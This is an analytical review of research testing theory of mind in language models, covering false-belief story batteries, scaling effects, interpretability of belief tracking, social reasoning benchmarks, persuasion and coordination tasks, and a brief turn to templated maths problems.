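Testing many open models with known parameter counts on the same stories makes it easier to isolate the effect of size. Two research groups have done this with the same 192 short passages, and other groups have examined the internal workings of some of these models to see how they arrive at their answers.

### The battery and how it is scored

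Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, wrote the passages to find out how much belief reasoning a system can learn from text alone. There are twelve scenarios. In each, one character puts an object somewhere and a second character moves it. Sean, for instance, puts his book in a box, and Anna moves it to a basket. Four two-way choices give each scenario sixteen versions:

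- Sean watches Anna move the book, or he is in the kitchen at the time.
- The last sentence begins "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the".
- The first location the passage mentions is the box or the basket.
- The last location it mentions is the box or the basket.

Every passage mentions both locations twice, so a model that always names the first location mentioned, the last one mentioned, or the place where the object started scores 50%. An overall score of 75% is still ambiguous, because the model could have scored 75% on every kind of passage, or 100% on false-belief stories and 50% on their true-belief controls.

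The model's answer is again whichever location it gives the higher probability as the next word. The researchers express this comparison as log-odds, log p(original location) − log p(new location). A positive value counts as choosing the original location, which is right if Sean missed the move and wrong if he saw it. If a model gives "box" a probability of 6% and "basket" 2%, its answer is "box", even though 92% of the probability went to other words. Limiting the choice to two locations made little difference for GPT-3, which scored 74.5% by this method and 73.4% when its single most likely word had to be correct.

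The human benchmark comes from 1,156 people recruited online, who each read one passage and filled in the last word. Trott and colleagues kept only 613 of the answers, mainly because 513 people failed at least one of two questions about where the object was at the start and at the end. The remaining answers were 82.7% correct, compared with 55.8% when nobody is excluded and 73.1% when only answers that named neither location are removed. The highest figure is probably the best estimate for attentive readers, since three quarters of the wrong answers to the check questions named neither location, which suggests that those people had not read the passage. But GPT-3's answers were not filtered in a similar way, and it failed at least one check question on 14% of the items, so the 8-point gap between GPT-3 and people is less certain than it looks.

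Jones, Trott and Bergen, in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*, tested four base versions of GPT-3 on the battery. From smallest to largest, the models scored 51%, 46%, 48% and 61%. Outside estimates give the smallest about 350 million parameters and the largest 175 billion, so a 500-fold increase in size added ten points, and all of the gain came between the two largest models. A version of the largest model that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions scored 74%. As in Kosinski's tests, this later training raised the score at least as much as size did.

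### Eight points for every tenfold increase

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on 41 open models from five families: Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5. After a correction for multiple tests, 14 of the 41 reliably leaned more towards the new location when the character had seen the move. Average accuracy was 56.4%, not far above guessing, and the best models reached 74.5%, the same score as GPT-3.

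They then related accuracy to the number of parameters, the number of training tokens and whether the model was instruction-tuned. Only the number of parameters had a reliable effect, and each tenfold increase added about 8 percentage points. All three properties together explained only 44% of the variation between models. The lack of a reliable effect for training tokens is weak evidence that data does not matter. Models in a family usually share most of their training method, so the token count varies mainly between families, which also differ in many other ways.

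At 8 points per tenfold increase in size, the best model would have to be about ten times larger to match people. Trott and colleagues tested seven larger models separately, and the results give little support to this extrapolation. All seven responded to what the character had seen, but their scores ranged from 57.8% for an instruction-tuned Mixtral to 73.4% for Llama 3 70B Instruct. None beat the best model in the main sample, which has 13 billion parameters. The researchers did not test the leading closed models, so the trend could change at sizes outside the range they studied.

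The sentence-completion format might also disadvantage instruction-tuned models, because they are trained to answer questions. Trott and colleagues therefore rewrote the passages as questions for the 21 tuned models. Average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%, but the best models did not improve.

### Where larger models get worse

Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that larger models do better on false-belief stories but worse on the controls for those stories, a split that a single average hides. They tested models with 270 million to 70 billion parameters, and the split is clearest in the OLMo 2 family. The table shows the accuracy of the base models at the end of pre-training. Each figure in the first four rows is based on 48 passages.

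| Story and last sentence | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, "goes to get" | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| False belief, "thinks" | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| True belief, "goes to get" | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| True belief, "thinks" | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

The average rises at every step, by about 14 points per tenfold increase in parameters, a steeper rise than the trend across families. Over the same range, accuracy on true-belief stories ending in "thinks" falls from 36 of 48 passages to 17.

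The smallest model, with 1B parameters, names the new location about three quarters of the time, and what the character saw has almost no effect on its answer. After "thinks", it names the original location in 29% of the stories where he missed the move and in 25% of those where he saw it. It does well on the true-belief stories only because its usual answer happens to be right there, so its success on them doesn't show that it understood the stories and the largest model does not.

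For the 32B model, the same two figures are 98% and 65%, a difference of 33 points. When the sentence uses "goes to get", the difference grows from 2 points in the smallest model to 58 in the largest. Larger models are therefore much more sensitive to what the character saw. But their default answer also changes, since the smallest model favours the object's current location, while the largest, after "thinks", favours its previous one.

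The OLMo 2 results suggest that size improves belief tracking but does not make it robust on its own, because performance on the controls did not improve along with performance on the famous version of the story. The 32B model's strict accuracy on true-belief stories, across both wordings, is at most 35%.

The two groups disagree about the OLMo 2 13B base model. Trott and colleagues list it among the best of their 41 models, but in Kouwenhoven and colleagues' results it scores 64%, behind the 32B model. Kouwenhoven and colleagues adjust the probabilities to make sure that the model is predicting a whole word and not the beginning of a longer one, which may explain part of the difference. The disagreement is about as large as the average effect of a tenfold increase in model size, so small differences between models are weak evidence that one is better than another.

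Kouwenhoven and colleagues also tested 50 saved versions of each OLMo 2 model from different points in its pre-training. The 7B model scored over 80% on a grammar test within 25 billion tokens, but it needed at least 300 billion to settle above chance on the belief stories. Its scores then fluctuated, and its false-belief accuracy fell. Across the family, the gap between the two kinds of story appeared during pre-training, before any tuning, and training on more text did not close it.

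### What the word "thinks" suggests

Kouwenhoven and colleagues trace the problem to how people use "thinks" in ordinary English. A speaker who knows that a shop is shut would normally say "Ed knows the shop is shut", because "Ed thinks the shop is shut" suggests that it may be open. If people often write "thinks" before things that are uncertain or untrue, a model trained on their writing could learn that what follows the word tends to be false. Given "Ed thinks the keys are in the", the model would then favour a place where the keys are not. This would make it more accurate when Ed missed the move and less accurate when he saw it, which is the pattern in all but the smallest OLMo 2 model.

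When Trott and colleagues reanalysed the human answers, they found that people also chose the original location more often after "thinks". The effect was about as strong in people as in the typical model of the 41. However, whether the character had seen the move affected people's answers more than it affected any model's. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür give a similar explanation for why children fail true-belief controls, which is that a listener may not expect anyone to ask about a belief that is obviously true.

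It therefore seems harsh to call the models' sensitivity to "thinks" a shortcut, since it reflects a real pattern in how people use the word. But it often wrongly outweighs a plain statement that the character watched the move. Increasing model size doesn't seem to fix this, since the effect of "thinks" was stronger in the larger of the 41 models.

To test the explanation, Kouwenhoven and colleagues changed the internal activations of OLMo 2 7B Instruct while it read the passages. They took pairs of passages that differed only in the last sentence, which used either "thinks" or "goes to get", and recorded the difference in activations at the last token. They built a "think vector" from the differences in eleven scenarios, then added it to the model's activations, or subtracted it, on the twelfth.

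Adding the vector to passages with "goes to get" raised accuracy on false-belief stories and lowered it on true-belief stories, as if the sentence had said "thinks". Subtracting it did the opposite. For true-belief stories that did say "thinks", subtracting the vector improved accuracy. Contrary to this pattern, adding the vector to false-belief stories that already said "thinks" made the model slightly worse, perhaps because the addition was redundant and disrupted the model.

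The experiment shows that the last sentence can push the model towards one location or the other regardless of what the character saw. It is weaker evidence about the word "thinks" itself, because the vector also contains other differences between the two sentences. One describes a belief and the other an action, and one ends in "in the" and the other in "from the". Testing "knows" and "believes" would help separate the effects of these differences. If the proposed explanation is right, "believes" should produce the same bias as "thinks", and "knows" should remove or reverse it.

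### Reasoning models that could not reason first

Four of the models Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested had reasoning training (two versions each of OLMo 3 and Qwen 3). In their statistical model, reasoning training brings a general gain of 0.74 in log-odds, with reductions of 1.09 for false-belief stories with "goes to get" and 0.93 for true-belief stories. The net losses are small and the estimates are imprecise; the 95% interval for the 1.09 reduction runs from 0.24 to 1.93. The researchers nevertheless conclude that reasoning training makes models better at the famous kind of question but less robust more broadly.

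This is compatible with de Haan and colleagues' finding that Claude did better on altered stories with thinking switched on, because the two groups measured different things. The score on the 192 passages depends on the next word after the unfinished sentence, so a reasoning model has no chance to write out its thinking. Reasoning training mostly rewards the answer that comes after the thinking and does little to keep the immediate guess accurate, so that guess could get worse even as the final answer improves.

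Even Claude without thinking could write an explanation along with its answer, which the models on the battery could not. It answered all the standard false-belief stories correctly, so its disadvantage appeared mainly on harder or altered ones.

The difference in method does not show that written thinking would fix the true-belief errors. OpenAI's o3-mini thought before answering, and it got worse on true-belief questions when it thought for longer. A direct test would be to run the same OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 models on the battery with and without written thinking. Kouwenhoven and colleagues report only the results without it, which provide little evidence of how these models perform in normal use.

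### How a model keeps track of who believes what

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced the computation inside Llama 3 70B Instruct, because a correct answer alone doesn't show whether the model used a shortcut. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer, Carla fills another with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The question might be what Carla believes is in her container.

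The model gives each character, container and drink an internal tag that records whether it came first or second. By the middle layers, the model has stored the tags for Carla and her container with the word "coffee". When the question mentions Carla and her container, the model copies their tags to the end of the text and uses them to find the matching entry in the story. This produces another tag, meaning roughly "the second drink". Some layers later, the model uses that tag to fetch the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a lookback.

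They tested this account by copying the model's internal activity from one story into another. The right answer to the original story was "coffee", the second drink mentioned. The right answer to the story they copied from was "tea", the first drink mentioned. When they copied the activity at the last token from a late layer, the model answered "tea", so that layer already encoded the word itself. When they copied it from an earlier layer, the model answered "beer", which was the first drink in the original story and the wrong answer to both. At the earlier layer, the model had evidently represented the answer as the first drink but had not yet retrieved which drink that was.

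Another lookback handles statements about who can see whom. If the story says that Bob can observe Carla's actions, then to answer a question about Bob's beliefs, the model uses this statement to retrieve what Carla did.

Memorised answers would not produce "beer" in the copying experiment, so the result is good evidence that these models follow a systematic procedure on such stories. Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism in Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 405B. But they analysed only stories that the model had answered correctly, and the stories state outright who can see what. GPT-4's trouble with transparent bags came at an earlier step, when it had to infer what someone knew without being told, and a model with a sound lookback mechanism could still fail at that step.

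### A stored value and a switch

Smaller models give some idea of when this ability appears. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) used very short stories. In one, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. The model must say what colour Carol thinks the cup is, and the right answer is blue. The researchers varied who painted first, so that a model could not succeed by repeating the last colour mentioned.

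Three models with about 3 billion parameters failed this test, and three with 7 billion passed it. Qwen2.5 3B scored 87% overall, but it did 28 points better when the painter whom Carol saw came last. Pythia 2.8B favoured the most recent colour. The 7B models did well in either order, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, whose sizes are unpublished, made no errors. Qwen was the only family with models of both sizes, so differences between families may explain part of the gap between the 3B and 7B results.

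The boundary also depends on the prompt. With four worked examples, a 3B model reached 87% on the painting stories regardless of order. It had more trouble with a second task, in which the passage says that Anna believes the cup is blue but it is really red, and the question is about either the belief or the fact. Worked examples raised a 7B base model to 95% on this task, but they led the 3B model to answer by sentence order. The smaller model could work out a belief from what someone saw, but it could not reliably keep a belief separate from a conflicting fact.

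Steele and colleagues then looked for small parts of the larger models' activity that control the answer, and found two that act at different points in the text. The first, which they call a value slot, holds the colour. Copying its contents from another passage changes the model's answer to that passage's colour, and this works almost equally well for questions about beliefs and about reality. The part of the slot that controls the answer therefore does not determine whether the colour is someone's belief or a fact.

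The second part, called a router, works like a switch when the model reaches the question. In one experiment, copying the router's activity from a passage about a belief involving a different object and colour made the model report the colour Anna believed the cup to be instead of its true colour. This happened every time, and the model never gave the colour from the other passage. Removing the router's activity from OLMo 2 7B cut its accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect.

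This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models only repeat a familiar or recent word, because they keep two colours available and use the question to choose between them. But this mechanism does not guarantee a correct answer in a longer story. With worked examples, the OLMo 2 7B base model got 90% of Steele and colleagues' belief questions and 97% of their reality questions right, but it averaged only 57% on the 192 passages. The worked examples, which the battery does not include, may explain some of the difference. The longer passages also require the model to work out what the character saw before it can choose the right location, and the mechanism may fail at that step.

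### The same mechanism in photographs and computer code

A model might still have learned an abstract script for false-belief stories, in which someone leaves, an object moves, and the right answer is the old location. The photograph comparison by Sahin and colleagues already counts against this, and they also tested the model on Python programs, which contain no people or stories. The instruction `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy of a list, which keeps its old contents when the original changes, like the belief of someone who has left the room. The instruction `b = a` only gives the same list a second name, so any change to the list also appears in `b`, as it would in the belief of someone who stays and watches.

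In Qwen2.5 14B, largely the same attention heads that track outdated beliefs and photographs also responded to outdated copies in code. Sahin and colleagues selected 22 of these heads and measured how their output changed when information became outdated. They then added that change to the heads' output while the model read belief stories. This shifted the model's preference towards the other answer by 20.9 logits (the units of the model's raw scores for each word) when the change had been measured on belief stories, 23.2 when measured on photographs, and 15.6 when measured on Python code. A separate group of heads in later layers then retrieved the old or the current answer. The researchers found a similar split between the two groups of heads in Gemma 2 27B.

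The transfer was weaker in some other directions. On text about photographs, the change measured on code had only 23% of the effect of the change measured on photographs. So the tasks share machinery, but their signals are not fully interchangeable.

A memorised script about people and missing objects would not explain success on Python code. The mechanism also differs from a simple shortcut because it gives the right answer on the control, where the character's information is up to date. But a general ability to notice outdated information may be enough to pass the standard test.

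Sahin and colleagues used only three story templates, and each question had only two plausible answers. With two options, it is hard to tell whether a signal selects the right information or simply pushes the model towards the old or the new location. Kouwenhoven and colleagues' think vector produced such a push, so the word "thinks" may act on the same mechanism and switch the model's answer to the old location even when the character saw the move. This connection is a conjecture, and the two groups studied different models.

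## Nested beliefs, conversations and acting on what others believe

People have beliefs about each other's beliefs as well as about objects. Suppose Ben puts his keys in a drawer while Anna watches. He leaves the room, and Anna moves the keys to a bag. Anna thinks Ben believes the keys are in the drawer. Now suppose Ben saw the move through a window and Anna did not notice him. Ben knows the keys are in the bag, but Anna still thinks he believes they are in the drawer. What Anna thinks Ben believes depends on what she knows about him, and it may differ from what he actually believes.

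Psychologists call a belief about the world first-order, a belief about another person's belief second-order, and so on. Questions about nested beliefs differ more from the famous story than versions with a new label or a transparent bag do. Other tests differ from it by using realistic conversations or by requiring a model to act on what it has inferred about other people.

### Three tests of social reasoning

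*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave three such tests to nine models, some of which generate reasoning before answering. The first test, HiToM, goes up to fourth-order beliefs. In one story, five people are in a bathroom with a green pepper. Sophia moves the pepper from a suitcase to a bottle and leaves, and then Jacob leaves. Lily moves it to a pantry and leaves, and then Lucas leaves. Alexander puts it back in the suitcase. Where does Alexander think Lily thinks Jacob thinks the pepper is? The answer is the bottle, because Jacob left before Lily moved the pepper, and both Lily and Alexander saw him go.

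More nesting doesn't necessarily make such a question harder. In this story, the answer is always where the pepper was when the first of the people named in the question left, however many it names. A model that used this shortcut would do equally well at every level of nesting. HiToM also includes characters who lie to each other, which can make the shortcut fail.

ToMATO uses conversations between characters played by language models. In one, Liam presses his friend Ethan, whose restaurant is losing money, to say what is wrong. The question is how Liam feels at that moment. The options include frustration that Ethan isn't being open and anxiety about raising a sensitive subject. ToMBench uses short stories about beliefs, desires, emotions and intentions. In one, a manager reads an employee's review form and then nods to him as he walks past. The expected answer is that the manager wants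 to tell him he is getting a high evaluation, but the nod could also be a greeting. A model can therefore lose marks on these two tests by choosing a reasonable answer. Gong and colleagues do not report human scores on any of the three tests.

### Separating size from thinking

Qwen3, Alibaba's open model family, allows the cleanest comparison because its 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models can each answer with or without thinking, using the same weights.

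| Model | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, no thinking | 55.8% | 70.5% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking | 48.1% | 64.8% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3 32B, no thinking | 58.6% | 73.2% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3 32B, thinking | 68.0% | 71.4% | 77.5% |

The larger model did better in all six comparisons. When the models answered without thinking, however, its advantage on HiToM came almost entirely from questions about where the object really was, on which it scored 97% and the smaller model 85%. On questions about beliefs, from first to fourth order, both models averaged about 49%, even though the larger one had four times as many parameters.

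With thinking, the larger model averaged 60% on the belief questions and the smaller one 39%. Much of this gap may come from how the two models used their thinking time rather than from their size. When Gong and colleagues stopped the smaller model's thinking after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its overall HiToM score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, which is higher than the larger model's score without such a limit.

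Thinking also lowered both Qwen models' scores on ToMATO but raised them on ToMBench. On ToMBench's belief questions, it raised the 8B model's score from 66% to 83%. The other model families showed the same pattern, although some of the differences were tiny. GPT-4o beat the reasoning model o3 by half a point on ToMATO.

On HiToM, DeepSeek-V3, which does not think before answering, scored between 60% and 65% at every order from first to fourth. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, fell from 76% on first-order questions to 20% on fourth-order ones. V3 may be using a method that ignores depth, such as the shortcut about who left first, which would explain its steady scores. This is only a guess, but it is a reason not to treat V3's 61% on fourth-order questions as proof of fourth-order reasoning.

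Gong and colleagues argue that thinking and non-thinking models have complementary strengths because they solve different questions. Qwen3 32B answered 107 of 240 fourth-order questions correctly with thinking and 97 without, but only 58 correctly in both modes. If the two sets of correct answers were unrelated, they would share about 43 questions. The actual overlap is only a little larger, so luck may explain many of the differences between the two modes.

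### Does long thinking harm social reasoning?

Gong and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning hurts performance, at least on complex questions. o3's HiToM score fell from 83.8% to 69.3% when they raised its reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest. Stopping the reasoning early helped the open models. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers were mostly very long, with a large peak at 8,000 to 10,000 characters.

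Removing the answer options also raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 54.9% to 69.1% and that of Qwen3 8B with thinking from 48.1% to 62.9%, but Qwen3 8B without thinking fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. Gong and colleagues conclude that the options lead reasoning models to look for a justification for each one instead of working through the story.

A simpler explanation for much of this is the limit on output length. Gong and colleagues capped each model's output at 2,048 tokens wherever they could. A token of English averages about four characters, so the cap is roughly 8,000 characters, which is where DeepSeek-R1's errors start to become frequent. A model that reaches the cap before answering gets no credit, even if its reasoning was correct up to that point.

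A token limit that cut answers off would produce most of the pattern. Deeper questions take longer to work through, so more answers would be cut off. Raising o3's reasoning effort would make this worse if the limit included its hidden reasoning. Stopping the thinking early would leave tokens for an answer. Removing fifteen answer options could also help, because the model would no longer use tokens to check them. Qwen3 32B did best on HiToM with a thinking limit of 2,000 tokens. If its whole output was normally limited to 2,048 tokens, the thinking limit removed almost none of its thinking, so the benefit must have come from making it answer.

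Gong and colleagues don't report how many answers were unfinished, so we can only estimate how many would explain DeepSeek-R1's scores. If R1's finished answers were as accurate as V3's, about 21% of its HiToM answers would have to be unfinished to produce its overall score. At fourth order, the figure would be 68%. That is high, but a large share of R1's errors on the deepest questions were very long answers.

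The limit probably does not explain everything. Gong and colleagues read incorrect reasoning and found real mistakes, such as updating a character's belief after he had left the room. On ToMATO, where long answers were less of a problem, thinking still lowered both Qwen models' scores, much as longer thinking had lowered o3-mini's scores on true-belief questions.

Gong and colleagues suggest that long thinking helps in mathematics because a model can check each step, whereas it has little to check in social questions. Their own results don't fit this explanation well. Thinking lowered scores most on HiToM, where answers follow from the story by fixed rules and a model can check its steps much as it would in mathematics. It helped on ToMBench, which is much more open to interpretation. The study also didn't include a mathematics test under the same output limit, which might have lowered mathematics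 scores too.

The results show that more thinking can lower scores when the output limit is tight, but they do not establish that it makes a model's social reasoning worse. Rerunning HiToM with a much higher limit and counting unfinished answers would largely settle this. Until someone does, the HiToM results are also weak evidence about the effect of model size, because the smaller Qwen model may have reached the limit more often.

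### Correct answers with mistaken beliefs behind them

A model's final answer reveals little about the beliefs it has attributed to the characters. Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice then moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box while wrongly attributing to him the belief that Alice thinks the ball is in the basket. Bob doesn't know she moved it.

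In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) looked for such mistakes by having models list what every character in a story believes. They used 895 stories from ToMBench and scored each list by F1, which rewards a model for finding the expected beliefs and penalises it for adding others. In a separate task, they gave the models the expected beliefs and had them label each one, for example as true or false, and as private or shared. The table shows the results for a smaller and a larger model from each of three families.

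| Family | Parameters | Listing beliefs (F1) | Labelling beliefs | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 8B → 32B | 43 → 52 | 64% → 79% | 63% → 70% |
| Llama 3 | 8B → 70B | 37 → 47 | 63% → 80% | 61% → 71% |
| Mistral | 24B → 123B | 56 → 54 | 81% → 85% | 71% → 74% |

Larger models mostly did better on all three tasks. The exception was a pair of Mistral models, the smaller of which was released later, so newer training may have made up for its size. This exception also depends on which model judged the answers. GPT-5 decided which beliefs matched the expected list, but when the researchers used Llama 3.3 70B instead, the two Mistral models changed places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the expected lists, after a check against 21 stories that people had annotated, so the scores partly measure agreement with Claude. Bawatneh and colleagues do not report how well people do on the full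 set.

The models ranked differently on listing beliefs than on answering questions. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, came second at listing beliefs but answered only 54% of the questions correctly. The models were also weak at judging whether information was private, shared or public, with accuracies between 56% and 75%. In some stories, a model answered every question correctly while treating an absent character as knowing what had happened. A correct answer is therefore weaker evidence of belief tracking than it appears, even when the question is new to the model.

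### One model of the mind or several?

Psychologists often describe theory of mind as a causal theory. People assume that beliefs and desires cause actions, and they use this assumption both to predict what someone will do and to infer the beliefs behind an action. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested whether GPT-4o has a single theory of this kind.

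In their first task, Jason stands in a room next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. His beliefs about the contents may be wrong, and he may like both fruits or only one. The researchers asked GPT-4o which container he would open in all 243 combinations. They compared its answers with those of a rule-based model of human judgement, which weighs how much Jason wants the fruit he expects to find against the effort of walking. GPT-4o agreed with this model more than with simpler versions that left out his beliefs, his desires or the distance.

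The second task was meant to be the same problem in different terms. A visitor to a foreign film festival can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90, and each is an action film, a romance or an action-romance. If GPT-4o had one abstract theory, its answers should have matched across the two tasks, but its predictions correlated at only 0.48. When it worked backwards from actions, its inferences correlated at 0.78 for beliefs but only 0.18 for desires.

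However, the two tasks are not fully equivalent. Someone who likes apples and dislikes oranges can take just the apple from a box that holds both, but someone who likes action films and dislikes romances cannot watch only the action half of an action-romance, and might sensibly wait 85 minutes for a pure action film. This happens in 2 of every 27 combinations of beliefs and desires, which is substantial given that the rule-based model chooses the farther or later option in only 4 of every 27. Waiting 85 minutes is also much more of a burden than walking 50 steps. Muchovej and colleagues did not test people, whose answers might also have differed between the two tasks.

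Their last test avoids this problem because it stays within one task. They took the beliefs and desires that GPT-4o had inferred from an action and checked whether it would predict the same action from them. It often did not, and Muchovej and colleagues conclude that its predictions are unrelated to its inferences. An earlier version of the paper, in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), reported that the predictions matched the inferences more often than not. With only two possible actions, they would match fairly often by chance, so this result does not show that GPT-4o is consistent, but calling its predictions and inferences "unrelated" may be too strong.

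The model's failure to reproduce its own predictions involves barely any change in format, so it is better evidence of a missing ability than the mismatch between fruit and films. The result covers only one model from May 2024, which answered without reasoning first. Muchovej and colleagues expect other models to fail in the same way, but they tested no others and so did not compare models of different sizes.

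### Bringing about a belief

A model can also predict someone's behaviour and fail to use the prediction. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player might correctly predict that their opponent will play rock every time, but keep playing scissors and lose every round. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, call the ability to predict others literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt to them functional theory of mind. They found that many open models were good at predicting their partners but poor at adapting to them, even when the partners were very simple.

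*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) uses the term planning theory of mind for the ability to change what others believe by understanding their minds. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested this ability without conversation, in a task called NCP-ExploreToM. The player moves people and objects between rooms until everyone believes what the instructions require. For example, Olivia must end up in the cafeteria believing that the laptop is in the break room, when it is in the reception. A player can put Olivia and the laptop in the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to the reception.

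Of the 600 tasks, 440 required at least one false belief. Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a story with questions, and a model passed only if it answered all of them correctly. The table shows the results for tasks with false beliefs.

| Player | Answering questions | Acting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
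| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| People | not tested | 55% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

Gemini and the two newer Claude models were much worse at acting than at answering questions, as Riemer and colleagues would predict. GPT-5 was about equally good at both, so not all language models have this gap. GPT-5 also succeeded at acting in 74 of the 102 tasks where it had failed the questions, so its answers were a poor guide to whether it could act successfully.

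Acting is hard partly because the player must plan several moves and keep every goal satisfied at once, which has nothing to do with beliefs. But tasks with only true beliefs also require planning, and the models did better on them. For Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success on a task with a false belief were about a sixth of the odds on a true-belief task. On the 192 passages, by contrast, the open models got worse on true-belief stories as they got larger. In the acting tasks, a true belief is easier to bring about because the character only needs to watch, whereas a false one requires the player to hide something from the character.

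The human score comes from 40 people recruited online, who first had to pass two practice tasks and who moved the characters with a mouse. In a pilot study, people did unexpectedly badly on a text version like the one the models received. Slater and colleagues suspected that the text was too unfamiliar, so they switched to pictures. Unfamiliar text could also make models fail. And because GPT-5 received text while people received pictures, the difference between their scores may partly reflect the difference in format.

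Slater and colleagues also report that models were more sensitive than people to a task's setting, such as a hotel or a wedding reception. On false-belief tasks, the standard deviation of GPT-5's success rate across settings was about 4 points, compared with 2 for people. But each setting had only 88 such tasks, so chance alone could produce variation of about 4 points, and the difference is weak evidence that GPT-5 is less robust than people.

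The two Haiku models from 2024 almost never succeeded, while the models from 2025 succeeded on a third to four fifths of the tasks. But Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models, so size and generation changed together, and none of the companies has published parameter counts for the newer models. The results show that at least one model now largely avoids this failure, but not whether scale was responsible.

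### Deciding whom to tell

Characters in NCP-ExploreToM go wherever the player sends them. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead tests teams of two to four AI agents in a simulated house, where each agent has to work out what the others need to know. Each agent knows things the others don't, can't enter some rooms and can send only a few messages. The team passes if every object ends up in the right place. Afterwards, the researchers question each agent about what the others know.

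Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor coordination, including messages to the wrong teammate and requests to enter a room the teammate was barred from. In one example, only the first agent knew that a picture frame belonged in cabinet 43, and it spent fifteen turns on other jobs without telling anyone. The second agent guessed cabinet 40 and sent the third to put the frame there. By the time the first agent shared the right number, the third could no longer act on it.

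The tasks come in a standard set and a hard set. On the hard set, no model completed the same task in all three attempts. On average, models succeeded in 5% of attempts, while they passed 45% of the tests of what their teammates knew. Juneja and colleagues present this as a gap between reporting beliefs and acting on them.

The gap looks less general on the standard set, where Gemini Pro completed 39% of the tasks but passed only 28% of the belief tests, and Gemini Flash completed 43% and also passed 28%. On the hard set, Gemini Pro's score on the belief tests rose to 63% while its success at the tasks fell to 7%. The belief questions were evidently easier for it on the hard set even though the tasks were harder, so the difference between the two scores is not a reliable measure of how well a model acts on the beliefs it can identify.

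The near-zero success rates are also partly due to how the researchers chose the tasks. They kept a task only if a model failed it with private information and passed it when every agent knew everything. They also wrote new tasks using examples that recent models had failed. The scores therefore don't show how often these models would fail at ordinary teamwork.

The same selection rule does help distinguish a missing ability from an unfamiliar format. When the agents shared all their information, the team succeeded in the same house with the same objects and commands, so an unfamiliar format cannot fully explain the failures of the model used in this check. In another experiment, Juneja and colleagues let the private notes include instructions about whom to tell and what to say, and the average success rate rose from 27% to 44%. This suggests that deciding what to communicate is a real weakness.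 Weaker models such as DeepSeek-V3.2, which completed only 2.5% of the standard tasks, may still fail many tasks because they have trouble moving around the house.

The comparisons by size are inconclusive. GPT-5.4 completed 17.5% of the standard tasks and GPT-5.4-mini 10.8%, but with 40 tasks and three attempts at each, that difference could easily be due to chance. Some of the mini model's attempts were missing, and Juneja and colleagues counted those as failures. On the hard set, both models scored 3.3%. Gemini Flash did about as well as Gemini Pro on the standard tasks, although Google sells Flash as the smaller and cheaper model. Juneja and colleagues did not test people, who might also struggle to coordinate a household with one message each.

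## Test questions with new wording and new numbers

Belief stories are hard to alter without making the answer debatable, and someone has to write each new version by hand. School arithmetic is easier to vary because a computer can put new numbers into a word problem and calculate the new answer. Researchers can therefore produce thousands of variants and mark the answers automatically.

In an early study, *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning with Language Models* (2022), Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues tested whether models changed their answers when a new number changed the result and kept them when only the story changed. OpenAI's GPT models did not improve steadily with size, but the 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 did far better on both tests than the smaller models.

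### Turning a problem into a template

The best-known experiment of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They turned each of 100 problems from GSM8K, a widely used collection of school maths problems, into a template. *MGSM-Pro* (2026), by Xu, Uemura and colleagues, later applied the method in nine languages. One of its templates shows how the method works. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four, and sells the rest for $2 each. How much does she make a day? The answer is (16 − 3 − 4) × 2, or $18.

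The template has blanks for the name, the number of eggs and the price, and a formula for the answer. In one possible variant, Zainabu's ducks lay 25 eggs and she sells the leftover ones for $3 each, so she makes $54. Another variant keeps Janet's numbers but adds that her uncle brings her 41 apples every week. The apples have nothing to do with the eggs, so the answer is still $18.

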